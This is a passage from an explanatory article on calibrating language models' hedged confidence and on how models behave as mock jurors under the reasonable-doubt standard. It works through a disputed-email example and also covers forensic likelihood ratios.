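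They scored faithfulness by comparing the internal confidence $C$ in an answer with how certain the answer sounds, $D$, which GPT-5 estimated from the wording:

$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

They averaged $F$ within each of ten bands of internal confidence and then across the bands. An answer without a hedge sounds certain, so $D$ is 1 and $F$ equals $C$. A model that never hedges therefore scores about 0.5. For the largest of the three models, OLMo2 13B, the results were:

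| Questions | Faithfulness before | When asked to hedge | After tuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (used in training) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 23.6% | 21.9% |
| Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 44.7% | 41.4% |
| TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 66.1% | 65.7% |

Tuning worked much better than asking for hedges, though it slightly reduced accuracy. But middling hedges can score well without being informative. A model that called every answer "possible", read as 0.5, would be off by 0.25 on average and would score 0.75 while conveying nothing about its confidence. The tuned model's hedges range from "impossible" to "certain". But a version trained to predict a number instead of a word scored even higher on PopQA, at 0.81, although it put fewer than 1% of answers above 0.70. It put none above 0.80, so it could not have given the disputed email 0.85.

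The tuned model is also less reliable at high confidence, the range that matters most to a court. It used "very likely" in about 70 of 932 test answers, and about 25 of those were less faithful than the untuned model's answers. Faithfulness dropped most on questions where the model's internal confidence was high, so it was probably using "very likely" where "nearly certain" would have been accurate. Some of its low-confidence hedges are also odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it sometimes answered that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell had, where "I don't know" would be more natural.

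Eikema and colleagues stress that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) had already tried to address this by training on correct answers. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

They first trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, in a form of faithful hedging. They sampled several paragraphs on a topic and had Claude 2 merge them into a summary that expressed more confidence in claims that appeared more often. The model learned from these summaries, then wrote new paragraphs for a simulated reader, who assigned probabilities to the possible answers to a quiz question. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

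Like the Brier score, this reward discourages exaggeration. If there are two possible answers and one has an 85% chance of being correct, text that leads the reader to put 0.85 on it earns an average reward of

$$0.85 \ln 0.85 + 0.15 \ln 0.15 = -0.42$$

Text that leads the reader to 0.99 earns −0.70. The trained model wrote, for example, that there was "a 75% chance" that a book was *Treasure Island*. The table compares its expected calibration error (ECE) with that of the same base model trained only to be factual:

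| Test | Who judged the text | ECE, factual training | ECE, hedging training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | People | 0.404 | 0.116 |
| Trivia | Simulated reader | 0.367 | 0.108 |
| Science exams | Simulated reader | 0.439 | 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions | Simulated reader | 0.620 | 0.342 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | Another model | 0.601 | 0.266 |

Calibration was very poor at the start. Readers of the factual model's text answered 59.6% of the questions correctly, and their calibration error of 0.404 equals the share they got wrong, so they were evidently close to certain of everything they read. The researchers had told them to ignore their own knowledge, which real readers would not do. Almost any sensible hedging would have helped such readers. Training on the summaries alone reduced the error to 0.163 with little change in accuracy, so most of the improvement in calibration came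 before the model received any reward for correct answers.

### Correcting hedges afterwards

The company's lawyers probably can't retrain a vendor's model, but they can correct its wording. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, rewrite a finished answer so that its hedges fit a corrected confidence. Suppose the document-review model names the employee in 17 of 20 runs. The method represents this as a Beta distribution with parameters 17 and 3, whose mean is 0.85. It then corrects the mean $\mu$ with a formula called Platt scaling:

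$$\mu' = \sigma\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\big)$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(\mu/(1-\mu))$, and $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability. The software fits $w$ and $b$ to earlier answers that it can mark right or wrong. If attributions rated 0.85 are right only 60% of the time on the lawyers' test emails, the fit might give $w = 1$ and $b = -1.33$. The log odds then fall from 1.73 to 0.40, and the mean falls to 0.60. The method keeps the sum of the parameters at 20, so the new distribution has parameters 12 and 8.

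Next, the software searches a list of hedges, each with a distribution for how confident it sounds. It shortlists the 30 with the closest means, keeps the five with the most similar distributions, and passes them to a language model that rewrites the sentence. In the ratings Duan and colleagues compiled from studies of people, "I think" averages 0.63, so the result might be "I think the employee sent the email."

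A faithfully tuned model would instead write "It is very likely that the employee sent the email", because Eikema and colleagues' table uses "very likely" for internal confidence between 0.80 and 0.90. If the corrected figure of 60% is right, "I think" would be more useful to the court. Without test emails, the lawyers have no basis for the correction, and "very likely" reflects only how often the model's runs agreed.

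Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five open models. When they measured confidence by agreement among 20 answers, rewriting reduced calibration error by 50% on exam questions, 59% on reading comprehension and 45% on questions about common misconceptions. It did better than asking the models to hedge or giving the rewriting model the target distribution without the suggested hedges. The researchers also report improved "faithfulness", by which they mean how little it would surprise a reader to learn whether the answer was right. This measure compares the hedge with the truth, so it is closer to calibration than to faithful hedging.

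Three small language models rated how confident each rewritten answer sounded, and no people judged the answers. The same three models had also rated the list of hedges. On a separate benchmark, their ratings correlated with people's at about 0.85. But if all three misrate a particular hedge, the method will use it wrongly and the evaluation won't detect the mistake.

Duan and colleagues leave the sentence alone and change the number attached to each hedge. Their method, VOCAL, starts from a model's answers to questions with known solutions, 300 from each set, and finds the hedge values $c_i$ that minimise

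$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\big[z_y \ln c_y + (1-z_y)\ln(1-c_y)\big] + \gamma \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}(c_i - c_j)^2$$

Here $z_y$ is 1 if answer $y$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $c_y$ is the average value of the hedges in that answer. If each answer had one hedge and the last term were missing, the best value for a hedge would be the share of answers containing it that are right. Tian and colleagues made this correction for early ChatGPT.

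The last term helps with rare hedges by pulling the values of similar hedges together. $W_{ij}$ is the similarity of two hedges, and $\gamma$ sets how strong the pull is. By default, VOCAL measures similarity by shared "3-grams". If these are runs of three characters, "likely" counts as more similar to "unlikely" than to "very likely", even though it is closer in meaning to "very likely". The pull is weak, so this probably has little effect.

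VOCAL's learned values separated right answers from wrong ones better than human values did. When Duan and colleagues used human meanings for GPT-4o's hedges on school mathematics, a right answer got a higher value than a wrong one only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With VOCAL's values, this rose to about 60%. In five of six comparisons, VOCAL also beat two measures based on the token probabilities of a single answer. For GPT-4o, VOCAL's average calibration error on three sets of questions was 0.131, and a further correction fitted to known answers reduced it to 0.028.

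The values for individual hedges are harder to trust. On science questions, GPT-4o's "likely" came out at 0.000, "very likely" at 0.355, "almost certain" at 0.677, "I think" at 0.710 and "absolutely certain" at 1.000. The researchers probably rescaled these values so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, as they did before measuring calibration error, since a literal 0.000 would mean that GPT-4o was never right when it said "likely". If so, the values show how the hedges rank, not how often each was right. The ranking is still a warning, because few readers would guess that GPT-4o's "I think" deserves slightly more trust than its "almost certain".

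VOCAL produces a decoder that maps a model's hedges to probabilities, but it doesn't change the model's text. A judge who reads "very likely" will still think of about 85%, even if the decoder assigns the phrase a different probability. To help the judge, the lawyers would have to print the decoded probability next to the phrase, or have software replace the phrase with one that people would take to mean that probability.

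### Hedges in new subject areas

A decoder also needs each hedge to correspond to about the same probability in every subject. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with seven models and seven sets of questions, including mathematics, medicine and US case law. They recorded how often each model was right when it used a given hedge, then used those figures as its confidence on new questions. The average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points on questions from the same set and 17.7 on questions from other sets. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number gave an error of 16.6 points, slightly lower than that of the decoded hedges on other sets.

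Even the order of the hedges changed from one question set to another. The average correlation between a model's rankings of its hedges on different sets was only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time. A hedge's accuracy tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy on each set, so answers with the same hedge were right more often on easy questions than on hard ones. More accurate models used their hedges more consistently. GPT-4o's error rose only from 8.6 to 11.8 points, and newer models may do better.

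Yeh and colleagues got more encouraging results: when they fitted the correction on one set of questions and applied it to another, calibration error still fell by 30% to 62%. A correction fitted on the misconception questions even reduced error on the exam questions more than one fitted on the exam questions themselves. The researchers explain that the models were only slightly miscalibrated on the exam questions, which left little error to fit the correction to.

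The two studies are compatible. Platt scaling adjusts just two numbers and can correct a general tendency to sound too sure, and that tendency may be much the same in many subjects. A decoder for individual hedges has to learn a separate value for each phrase, and those values are less stable.

This favours the simpler correction, Platt scaling, for the disputed email, particularly if the lawyers have few test emails. If a hedge appears in ten test emails and is right in six, the 95% interval for its true accuracy is about 31% to 83%. Learning a useful value for every hedge could therefore take hundreds of emails, while Platt scaling fits only two numbers and can use all the test emails together to do so.

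## Testing a model against reasonable doubt

Once the lawyers have a corrected probability, the court can compare it with the standard of proof. If a model gives the verdict instead, it has to apply the standard itself. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that, besides reading the evidence correctly, the model has to assess how certain it is, recognise when that falls short of what the law requires, and decide against the side that had to prove the fact. A model could estimate probabilities well and still convict when the probability of guilt is too low. Researchers therefore try to infer from a model's verdicts what probability, if any, it treats as enough.

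### Finding the threshold

Researchers can infer a model's threshold for conviction the same way they infer a juror's, by asking for both a probability of guilt and a verdict. Suppose prosecutors charge the employee over the disputed email, and someone gives the document-review model the file with an instruction on reasonable doubt. The model outputs a 0.85 probability of guilt and a verdict of "not guilty". If it applies a fixed threshold, that threshold is above 0.85, but one pair of answers isn't enough to tell how far above.

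Testing stronger and weaker versions of the file narrows the range. Adding a login record might raise the probability to 0.92, and adding a partial alibi might lower it to 0.75. If the model acquits at 0.75, 0.85 and 0.88 and convicts at 0.92 and 0.96, its implied threshold is between 0.88 and 0.92. Real verdicts can overlap. A model may convict at 0.87 in one run and acquit at 0.90 in another, so the best estimate is the cut-off that contradicts the fewest verdicts.

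Articles often report only averages, which still allow a rougher estimate. Let $m$ be the average stated probability, $s$ its standard deviation and $g$ the share of guilty verdicts. If the probabilities follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve and the model convicts whenever its probability exceeds a fixed threshold $t$, then

$$t = m + s \times \Phi^{-1}(1-g)$$

The last term is how many standard deviations above the average the threshold must be to leave a share $g$ of the curve above it. If half the verdicts are guilty, the term is zero and the threshold equals the average probability. If 21% are guilty, the term is 0.81.

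### Two mock-jury experiments

In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappala and colleagues (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment that Fraser and colleagues had run on people. The models read an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial, in 24 versions that varied the defendant's race and job, the number of accusers, and how many years passed before the report. GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every version 32 times, for 2,304 responses in all. On average, the models put the probability of guilt at 63.65%, compared with 58.82% for people, yet they returned guilty verdicts only 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people.

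Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, found a larger gap with a different case. In it, a masked man fires a shot into the floor while trying to rob a shop. Two days later, police stop the defendant's car and find a 9-mm handgun, which a firearms examiner compares with the bullet. GPT-4o judged the case 5,600 times after reading standard instructions on reasonable doubt. It convicted 9.4% of the time, compared with 50.4% for people in an earlier experiment by Garrett and colleagues. Their average estimates of the likelihood that the defendant fired the gun were much closer, at about 57% for GPT-4o and 63% for people. The article's text reports 575 convictions, but its table adds up to 525, which matches the 9.4%.

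The formula gives these implied thresholds:

| Who decided | Average probability | Standard deviation | Guilty verdicts | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models (Sun and colleagues) | 63.65% | 12.34 | 21% | about 74% |
| People, same case | 58.82% | 22–32 | 49% | about 60% |
| GPT-4o (Pompedda and colleagues) | 56.7% | 16.5 | 9.4% | about 78% |
| People, same case | about 63% | not reported | 50.4% | about 62% |

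The estimates for people hardly depend on the standard deviation, because about half of them convicted.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models required more proof than people did, and that this is arguably closer to what "beyond a reasonable doubt" means. The models' thresholds of 74% and 78% support the comparison with people, but they are well below the 90% that judges give on average when surveyed. A model with either threshold would convict the employee at 0.85, whereas the average judge would not. Under the cost formula, the models' thresholds imply that a false conviction is roughly three to four times as bad as a false acquittal, while the judges' average implies nine times.

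### Why the estimates are rough

GPT-4o's answers in the firearm case fit the assumption of a fixed threshold fairly well. The correlation between its stated likelihoods and its verdicts was 0.59. If the likelihoods were normally distributed and GPT-4o convicted whenever they passed a fixed threshold, a 9.4% conviction rate would produce a correlation of 0.57. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4o gave the verdict and the likelihood in the same response and could have made one fit the other.

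The 74% figure combines three models that behaved differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's probabilities averaged 62%, with a standard deviation of only 2.7 points. The regression tables imply that it convicted in about four of its 768 trials, while o1-preview convicted in about 27% and GPT-4o in about 35%. Applied to each model separately, the formula gives thresholds of about 69% for Claude, 74% for o1-preview and 65% for GPT-4o. Claude's figure is little more than a lower bound, because Claude almost never stated a probability high enough to convict on, and its real threshold could just as well be 90%.

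The published figures also disagree slightly. The text gives the combined standard deviation as 12.34, but the three models' own figures combine to about 9.2, which would lower the overall threshold to 71%. A pilot with only GPT-4o and Claude gives a threshold of about 69%, and the models in it convicted 26% of the time. The main study added nine questions, for example about the accuser's credibility, which the models answered before giving a probability and a verdict. Those questions may have affected the verdicts, just as estimating a probability first seemed to make Simon and Mahan's jurors more cautious.

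The low conviction rate in the firearm study comes mostly from how the researchers set up the trials. Half the trials included a cross-examination that attacked the examiner's methods. Half began with material from a 2016 report by a US presidential advisory council, which criticised firearm comparison and warned that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 46. Only 1,400 of the 5,600 trials had neither, and at least 520 of the 525 convictions came from those. GPT-4o therefore convicted in about 37% of the trials with neither challenge and almost never in the rest, whereas cross-examination had made little difference to people.

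The examiner's wording also mattered, and with one version GPT-4o convicted more often than people did, rather than less often. The US Department of Justice recommends that examiners say they would not expect to find the same combination of markings from another source. When the examiner used this wording and nobody challenged it, GPT-4o convicted in 152 of 200 trials (76%), while people who read that wording convicted 62% of the time. So GPT-4o wasn't generally reluctant to convict, but it responded much more strongly than people did to criticism of the expert.

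In another version, the examiner explained that the identification meant the bullet "more likely than not" came from the defendant's gun. The bullet was the main link between the defendant and the robbery, so a probability just above one half should fall far short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. People convicted 60% of the time, and GPT-4o convicted in 38% of the trials where nobody challenged the examiner. Either the people and the model took the examiner to mean something much stronger, or they convicted on evidence too weak to meet the standard.

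The thresholds calculated separately for the five wordings that reported a match range from 77% to 80%. The wording therefore seems to have changed how likely GPT-4o considered guilt, rather than how much proof it required. Each estimate still mixes trials with and without the challenges, so the underlying probabilities probably don't follow a normal curve.

Even if the calculation were exact, it would describe only one case per study. Judging a case 5,600 times reduces the effect of chance for that case, but we can't infer from that how GPT-4o would judge a burglary or a fraud. Both trials are fictional and have no known truth, so we can't check whether the models' probabilities are calibrated. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones may apply different thresholds.

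### Weak evidence or a high threshold

A low conviction rate can result from a high threshold for conviction or from low estimates of the probability of guilt. Distinguishing the two requires both the model's stated probability and its verdict. Sun and colleagues found that, on the same evidence, the odds of a guilty verdict were 1.58 times as high for White defendants as for Black defendants. The stated probabilities were also higher for White defendants, so the models may have applied the same threshold to biased estimates. In that case, a court would need to correct the estimates, because raising the threshold for everyone would leave the bias in place.

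Models can rate the strength of the same evidence very differently. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, asked hundreds of people to rate how incriminating four pieces of evidence were, from 0 to 10. They then gave three models those people's demographic profiles and asked the models to predict their ratings. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings were 2.34 points too low on average, and Gemini 2.5's were 0.81 points too high, so Gemini would convict more often even if both models applied the same threshold. GPT-4.1 came closest, but its typical error of 2.52 points was larger than the 2.03 points by which a typical person differed from the group's average.

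Harrington and Stillwell conclude that these models can't yet stand in for jurors. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, is more optimistic. He used nearly 10,000 simulated decisions to repeat three studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts. The models reproduced several patterns found in people. One, which textbooks get wrong, is that people judging negligence care more about whether someone did what others normally do than about costs and benefits. But a model can reproduce which facts make people harsher without matching how harsh people are, and a threshold depends on how harsh they are.

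### Whether the same evidence gets the same answer

A threshold is only useful if the probability compared with it is stable. Bessis, Wills and colleagues tested this in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026), using six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each case had one passage pointing to guilt and one pointing to innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read the passages in either order and rated guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half the trials, the models also gave a rating after the first passage. Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people had already done the same task.

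The table shows how much higher the final rating was, on average, when the incriminating passage came last:

| Who rated the cases | One rating at the end | Extra rating halfway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |

If the ten ratings are evenly spaced between 0% and 100%, GPT-4o's largest shift is 20 percentage points and GPT-5.2's is about 7. GPT-4o's shift is larger than the gap between its implied threshold in the firearm case and the judges' 90%. GPT-5.2 is much steadier, but a 7-point shift could still change the verdict in a case close to the threshold.

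The extra rating also raised GPT-4o's final ratings, by 0.70 points when the incriminating passage came first and by 1.27 when it came last. Bessis and colleagues tried instructions to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, and to be ready to justify the rating. The instruction to reason carefully reduced the effect of order on GPT-4o by about a third of a point, but no instruction removed it. The researchers did not ask for verdicts, so their results give no thresholds.

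In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) collected verdicts from 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 deliberately controversial cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. The models judged them while playing jurors with different political views. Each juror decided the case with and without a statement from the defendant, who might express remorse or claim self-defence. Wu scored each verdict for severity, from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the gravest crimes.

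Depending on the model, adding the statement changed the severity of 14% to 32% of the verdicts. For 15 of the 20 models, it made the verdicts harsher on average. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a harsher verdict in 13.7% of decisions and a milder one in 7.9%. For GPT-5.5, harsher and milder changes were almost equally common. Some of these changes are probably random, because a model can answer the same prompt differently twice. Others may be reasonable, since jurors should consider a defendant's account. Wu did not ask the models for a probability of guilt, so we can't tell whether the statements made guilt seem more likely or made the models stricter.

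### Models as judges of law

Experiments that cast models as judges mostly test questions of law, to which no standard of proof applies. *Judge AI* (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that human judges had already decided, varying how strongly precedent favoured one side and how sympathetic the defendant was. GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than the judges did, much as law students had. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports similar results for other leading models. It also describes an experiment on which state's law should apply to a car accident, which found no logical errors in GPT's legal reasoning. A model that follows clear precedent could still handle reasonable doubt badly, because no precedent sets a probability threshold for it.

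In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how much a judge model's decisions depend on the advocates' skill. They took 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the human judges had disagreed. Four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, wrote arguments for both sides. Another 20 models or settings then acted as judge, each time reading arguments by two different advocates. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so each advocate should win half the time if only the case matters.

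Stronger advocates won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge model. The strongest advocates beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. DeepSeek's chat model was the most easily swayed. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the least easily swayed, but Suttle and Lillis note that a judge model can seem independent because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

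These appeals depended on questions of law that experts could reasonably answer either way, so the results don't measure how models apply a standard of proof. But they suggest that if the document-review model in the email case read both sides' arguments before stating a probability, a better-written argument might change the 0.85 without any new evidence. The lawyers could test this by having writers of different ability argue each side from the same file.

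### ChatGPT and the dog in the car

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), an appeals judge in Washington, D.C., asked a model whether a claim was true beyond a reasonable doubt. A trial judge had convicted Niya Ross of animal cruelty for leaving her dog in a parked car for about an hour and 20 minutes, with the windows open a few inches, on a day when the temperature reached 98°F (37°C). Writing for the majority, Judge Shanker reversed the conviction because the prosecution had not shown how hot the car was or that the dog was in distress, and common knowledge about hot cars could not replace that evidence.

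Judge Deahl dissented, arguing that most people know such conditions would harm a dog. As a check, he described the conditions to ChatGPT and asked whether they were harmful, and it answered with an unqualified yes. He then asked about an earlier case, in which the court had reversed a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F (−4°C). ChatGPT said that the answer depended on several factors. Deahl restated the two answers in legal terms, saying that harm was beyond a reasonable doubt under the first set of conditions but not under the second.

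The majority replied by asking ChatGPT about the value of a ten-year-old Dodge. In another earlier case, the court had held that the evidence did not prove that one was worth more than $1,000. The answer was that the car was likely worth between $3,000 and $5,000, which the majority took as similar certainty about a fact the court had found unproved. Deahl then added the legal standard to the question. This time the answer was that the car was "likely" worth more than $1,000, but that whether this was true beyond a reasonable doubt depended on factors such as mileage. When he asked the same kind of question about the dog, the answer was "Yes, beyond a reasonable doubt".

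Deahl's follow-up shows that ChatGPT could treat "likely" and "beyond a reasonable doubt" as different levels of certainty. But he didn't ask for a number, so the exchange doesn't show what probability it would count as beyond a reasonable doubt. His question also left out evidence that mattered to the majority, including an animal control officer's testimony that Cinnamon "looked fine". He asked whether leaving a dog in such conditions is dangerous in general, whereas the court had to judge the evidence in one case. Deahl wrote that ChatGPT is not a good guide to what is common knowledge, since it can also supply many obscure facts. A concurring judge stressed that neither colleague had let the software make the decision.

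A different model might have given the dissent no support. In April 2025, the University of Melbourne's *Chatbot of the Common People* put the questions about the two dogs to ChatGPT-4o and Claude. Both responded that leaving the dog in the car was very dangerous. ChatGPT-4o agreed that its answer met the standard of reasonable doubt, while Claude responded that neither of its answers did. The two models apparently disagreed about what the legal phrase requires.

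### Varying the standard itself

The most direct test would be to give models the same cases under all three trial standards, but no one seems to have published such an experiment. Researchers could adapt Kagehiro and Stanton's experiment with mock jurors by giving a model the legal wording of each standard, a percentage, or both.

Each case would need several versions, with evidence ranging from weak to strong. Using the judges' average thresholds of roughly 75% for clear and convincing evidence and 90% for reasonable doubt, the right findings on whether the employee sent the email would be:

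| Probability | Preponderance | Clear and convincing | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Proved | Not proved | Not proved |
| 0.85 | Proved | Proved | Not proved |
| 0.95 | Proved | Proved | Proved |

Testing the model only at 0.85 could not show whether it distinguishes preponderance from clear and convincing evidence, because the finding is the same under both standards.

The researchers should ask for the probability and the finding in separate runs, so that one answer doesn't influence the other. They could then fit a curve to the share of runs in which the model finds the fact proved:

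$$\text{share}(p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(p-t)/w}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's average probability for that version of the case, and $t$ is the implied threshold, where the model finds the fact proved in half the runs. The width $w$ measures how gradually the share of such findings rises with $p$. Suppose two models both have a threshold of 0.80. When $p$ is 0.85, a model with a width of 0.02 finds the fact proved in 92% of runs, while one with a width of 0.10 does so in only 62%. The outcome for the employee would depend much more on chance with the second model.

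The stated probability should stay the same whichever standard applies. If the model gives 0.85 after reading the civil instruction and 0.70 after reading the criminal one, it is adjusting its estimate of the evidence to the standard. A court that then applied a strict threshold to the 0.70 would be counting the stricter standard twice.

If percentages change the model's verdicts as intended and the legal wording doesn't, as happened with Kagehiro and Stanton's jurors, developers could put a number in the model's instructions. That would make the threshold explicit and easier to check, but the courts' objections to numerical standards would apply again.

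The test would be more useful with old emails whose senders are known, because researchers could count the innocent people a model "convicts" under each standard. The evidence should concern the particular email, such as its style or a login record. If the evidence is only statistical, as in the case of the 25 prisoners, the model might acquit for that reason, and researchers could wrongly conclude that its threshold is above 96%.

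## Reporting a model's confidence to people who decide

When a judge reads that the employee "very likely" sent the email, the report will probably also explain the model's reasoning, and that explanation can change how much the judge trusts the conclusion. Rules also govern what experts should say in court and whether a judge or jury may hear the model's conclusion at all.

### What readers take from an explanation

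*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence, measured from their token probabilities, with the confidence that readers took from the models' text. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers showed the answers to 301 native English speakers in the United States. Each participant estimated the probability that the model was right on each of 40 questions, without seeing the model's own probabilities.

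In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the models' ordinary explanations. They consistently overestimated how often the models were right and were poor at telling which answers to doubt. GPT-3.5's and PaLM2's internal confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% of the time, and GPT-4o's was higher 78% of the time. The participants' confidence was higher for the right answer 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the others.

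The choice of questions probably explains part of the overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Someone who knew from experience that chatbots are usually right would have trusted them too much here, but less so on an ordinary mix of questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

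In the second experiment, the other 179 participants read explanations in which the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of its answer. Some explanations were long, some were short, and some gave no reasons. Participants were more confident in the answer when the model sounded surer, but also when the explanation was longer. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The extra words didn't help participants spot errors. They gave the right answer the higher probability 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

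This is a problem for the company's lawyers because a court needs reasons as well as a probability. Part of the problem may be that the models wrote their explanations after choosing an answer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it tends to continue with text that supports it. The lawyers could instead list the phrases that point to the employee and those that point to a colleague, with the earlier emails in which each phrase appears. A judge can check such a list much more easily than a fluent paragraph.

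The researchers also estimated what would happen if a model wrote "not sure" when its internal confidence was low, "somewhat sure" when it was moderate and "sure" when it was high. To do this, they kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In that subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used a system that always hedged this way, so it is unclear whether people would learn to trust its hedges or stop noticing them.

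Matching the wording didn't help participants answer the questions themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing the right one. A court is in a better position. It can act on its doubts without working out who sent the email, because the side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is too weak.

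### Whether hedges change what people do

In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested whether people rely less on AI answers that contain hedges. They asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly, although participants still followed some wrong AI answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

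This result is a reason to test the document-review model's wording on readers, because formal reports normally use the impersonal form, as in "it is very likely that". The result doesn't prove that first-person hedges work better, since two wordings with nearly the same effect can produce a clear result for one and an unclear result for the other.

Reliance on hedged answers also varies by language. In a 2025 study of five languages, Rathi and colleagues found that people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer when reading Japanese than when reading English. Terranova and colleagues note that Japanese speakers often soften statements to avoid sounding too assertive, so readers may take a hedge as politeness rather than doubt. Yet Japanese speakers in the same researchers' survey gave relatively low numbers to confident phrases, so a survey of what a phrase means may not predict whether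 readers will act on it.

### Why forensic experts report a ratio

Forensic scientists also have to report uncertain findings to courts. Professional guidance, particularly in Europe, often recommends that they state a likelihood ratio rather than the probability that the defendant is guilty or left a particular trace. That probability also depends on the prior odds, which Bayes' theorem multiplies by the likelihood ratio. An expert can estimate the ratio by finding out how often such evidence turns up when the claim is true and when it is false, but the prior odds depend on the rest of the case, which is the court's job to judge.

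Suppose the likelihood ratio is 1,000. If the prior odds are 1 to 100, the odds after the evidence are 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, they are 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. An expert who testified to 91% would be deciding the prior odds on the court's behalf without telling the court.

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. People can easily mistake this to mean that the claim is 1,000 times more likely to be true than false, an error lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. That second reading is correct only if the prior odds were even.

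The statisticians Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, object that the ratio also depends on judgment. Two experts who make different assumptions can get different ratios from the same trace. Lund and Iyer want experts to show how much the ratio changes under other reasonable assumptions.

The document-review model's 0.85 combines a likelihood ratio with prior odds, and a reader can't recover either from the figure alone. A probability of 0.85 is odds of 5.7 to 1. If the model started with equal probabilities for the four people with access to the account, the prior odds that the employee sent the email were 1 to 3, and the likelihood ratio is 17. If it started with even odds, the ratio is 5.7. If it relied only on the employee having written 85% of the account's messages, the ratio is 1, meaning the disputed email itself provided no evidence.

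The lawyers could measure the ratio using emails whose senders are known. Suppose they run the model on 100 emails by the employee and 100 by each of the three colleagues. It gives the employee a probability between 0.80 and 0.90 for 34 of the employee's emails and 6 of the colleagues' 300. The likelihood ratio for a result in that range is

$$\frac{34/100}{6/300} = 17$$

Of the 40 emails in that range, the employee wrote 34, or 85%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. But that holds only because the employee wrote a quarter of the test emails. If the other evidence in the case makes the employee a more or less likely sender than that, the same result leads to a different probability:

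| Probability from the other evidence | Prior odds | Probability after the model's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 15% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 65% |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 85% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 94% |

The same model result could therefore leave the company short of even the civil standard, or put the probability above the 90% that judges on average require for a criminal conviction. The calculation is valid only if the other evidence is separate from what the model used. If the judge's 50% rests on one of the employee's favourite phrases, and the model also used that phrase, multiplying would count it twice.

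### Words for likelihood ratios

Some forensic organisations publish scales that translate likelihood ratios into words. The table compares one that British forensic providers published in 2009 with one from a US working group on DNA analysis:

| Likelihood ratio | British scale | US DNA scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak or limited support | Limited support |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support | Limited support |
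| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support | Moderate support |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support | Moderate support |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong support | Strong support |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong support | Very strong support |

The document-review model's ratio of 17 is "moderate support" on the British scale and "limited support" on the American one. As with "likely", a reader needs to know which scale the writer used.

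These phrases describe how far the evidence should move a reader's opinion, not how probable the claim is. A ratio of 5,000 is "strong support" on the British scale, but if the prior odds are 1 to 50,000, the probability afterwards is only 9%, so "strong support" does not necessarily mean "probably true".

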